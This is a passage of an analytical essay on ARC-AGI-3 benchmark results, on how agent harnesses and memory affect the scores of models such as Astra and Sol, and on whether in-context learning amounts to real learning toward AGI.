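| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt describes this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Once the best models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even in games they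 could solve.

Astra was much less efficient with money. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### Where the learning is stored

Astra's parameters were the same with both harnesses and did not change during a game, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% must come from what the model could keep and reuse while playing. A person who forgot every move right after making it, and had only their own notes, would also play worse than someone who remembered the game.

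Preserving more of the earlier game and reasoning helped Astra more than raising its reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter beat Astra with maximum effort and the Standard harness by 34 percentage points. With no reasoning effort, there was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit may come from keeping a fuller record of the game. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score with the Standard harness.

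Sol had shown a similar gap in July. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol completes all six levels of a game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI had changed only two settings, turning on retained reasoning and compaction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Sol scored 38.3% with these settings. It scored 13.3% without them on the same public games. Its 7.8% score isn't a fair comparison because it came from the harder semi-private games.

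Astra's notes show some of this learning. It invented a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the effects of each control and its planned moves. When testers also let it write and run code, it built software for particular games. In a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle fights and predict the guards' patrols. The files then contained what it had learned about the maze, and another model could have used them. If somebody had deleted the files and the record of the game, Astra would have had to start again.

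People can also put their own learning into a harness. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game it stayed at 0%. The model benefited only where the strategies the researchers had worked out applied.

Chollet distinguishes harnesses that contain knowledge about the test from general settings available to every customer. He considers the general settings fair as long as testers report them and the cost. This distinction seems right for the learnability definition too, since remembering the last few minutes is part of how people learn, whereas using a strategy somebody else worked out is closer to installing a program.

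Some harnesses are hard to classify. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything the model has seen, and use it to plan. They report that this raised Sol's score on the public games to 95.35%. The method contains no solution to any particular game, but the researchers, not the model, worked out how to study a game. ARC Prize has not verified the result, and the score is somewhat inflated because the researchers reran low-scoring games and kept the better attempt.

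### How much had the models practised already?

A test of learning speed has to account for how much a system practised beforehand, which outsiders rarely know. The ARC Prize Foundation, which makes ARC-AGI-3, suspects that companies trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in the two earlier ARC tests. Those puzzles represent colours as numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model named the right colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour, which suggests it had seen such puzzles in training.

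Companies developed the later models after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained Claude Opus 5 on similar games, though there is no proof. Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way.

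Practice of this kind makes a high score weaker evidence that the system would be equally quick to learn something unlike a puzzle game.

Several companies have since caught up with Astra. On 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one score per model without naming the harness, so we can't tell from these figures how far the models have improved on Astra's 62.7%.

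Many smaller models still fail almost completely. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two earlier ARC tests but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. In the earlier tests, the system has to find a rule from a few worked examples, while in ARC-AGI-3 it has to decide what to try and work out the goal.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI. It stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Its earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the games as a "lowest common denominator" that required the same planning and adaptation as real-world tasks. The two statements are compatible, because an ability can be necessary for real work without being enough for it. But anyone who in March treated scores below 1% as strong evidence against AGI should now accept scores near 100% as some evidence for it.

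A perfect score also doesn't guarantee that a model is more useful. In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but thought it had become worse in many practical ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it concerns everyday work that the games don't test.

### A score that includes memory

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system still remembers a game a week later, but Hendrycks and colleagues include lasting memory in their performance definition of AGI. They divide human cognition into ten broad abilities, following a well-established psychological theory, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score.

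In October 2025, "A Definition of AGI" gave GPT-4 a score of 27% and GPT-5 a score of 57%. The models did well on tasks that relied heavily on knowledge, but had critical deficits in more basic abilities, particularly storing long-term memories. That memory deficit is a lack of continual learning. The scores are too old to describe the models of late 2026.

Adding up the scores makes this deficit look smaller than it may be. A system that was perfect at the other nine abilities but could store no new memories would score 90% and seem almost an AGI. Yet it would retain nothing from one day to the next, so it could never learn a job that took more than a day to learn, unless it already knew how to do it.

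The tests may also be less informative about machines than about people. A person who can repeat a story a week later can usually remember a colleague's instructions too, because both depend on the same memory. A model might repeat the story because its developers added a feature for saving text, and still fail to improve at its job.

### Is in-context learning enough?

Rich Sutton thinks a frozen model doesn't really learn. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, interviewer Sonya Huang objected that AI assistants remember things about her and learn in context. Sutton replied, "Their weights [parameters] never change." He finds it strange to claim PhD-level expertise for something that has stopped learning.

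Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed base their view on the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent can therefore only roughly approximate the world, and must keep adjusting its approximations to the part it is in. Sutton gives the example of what another person is thinking at this moment, which no training data could have included.

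A defender of in-context learning can accept all this. If a user explains what she is thinking, the explanation becomes part of the model's input, and the model can act on it. Astra likewise adjusted to games that were new to it while its parameters stayed fixed.

Fixed parameters don't by themselves rule a system out either, because every learning program has some part that stays the same. Legg's time-limited predictor, for example, never changes its code and learns by using a growing record of what it has observed. Whether a system can learn a task depends on whether the part that changes can hold everything the task requires and whether the fixed part can use it well.

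Long jobs may require a learner to remember more than short games do. The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, so there wasn't much to remember. Suppose a bookkeeper learns 20 small lessons a day, and each takes 200 words to write down. After ten years, at 250 working days a year, the notes would be 10 million words long. A model that relied on them would have to find the right ones for each new case, and it might not search for a lesson that was relevant. An experienced bookkeeper doesn't look up most of these lessons, because practice has changed how she reads a set of accounts. Other skills, such as a surgeon's sense of how hard to press, are difficult to write down.

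Changing the parameters during use would let a model absorb such lessons the way it absorbed its original training. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns a new task loses much of its skill at old ones. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. He and Javed hope to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The two founders were speaking on a venture capital firm's podcast, and they have yet to demonstrate such a system.

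Continual learning alone would not be enough, since a system could learn every day and remember everything but still need a million examples of each task. In-context learning is clearly enough for some unfamiliar tasks, but ARC-AGI-3 provides little evidence about whether it would be enough for an occupation that takes people years to learn.

### What counts as the system

The table shows how the result depends on whether testers define the system as a bare model, a model with its notes and tools, or a developer's whole operation.

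| What counts as the system | What practice can change | Result under the learnability definition |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen model, with nothing carried over between turns | Nothing | Fails if there is any accessible task it can't already do |
| The model with its notes, memory and tools | Notes, files and programs | Can learn some new tasks quickly; unknown for long occupations |
| The developer's whole operation | Everything, including the next model's parameters | Passes easily if its human staff count |

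Testing only the frozen model would be unfair, because nobody uses it that way. Even an ordinary conversation requires access to what the user said earlier. But if testers include the model's notes and tools, they should specify which ones, because that choice changed Astra's score by 37 percentage points.

Counting the whole operation makes the definition too easy to meet, because a company can learn almost any human job by having its employees learn it, even if it has no computers.

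The operation is a more interesting candidate if the machines must learn without those people. Javed asked what would happen if all the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the other laboratories went on holiday. He was talking about synthetic data, which is training material that computers generate, and he argued that people still decide which of it is good. One of his examples is a drone that finds its way by echoes, as a bat does. He thinks a laboratory today would need experts to work out what data to train the drone on. The machines would meet the definition on this task if the drone learned to fly without the experts' help.
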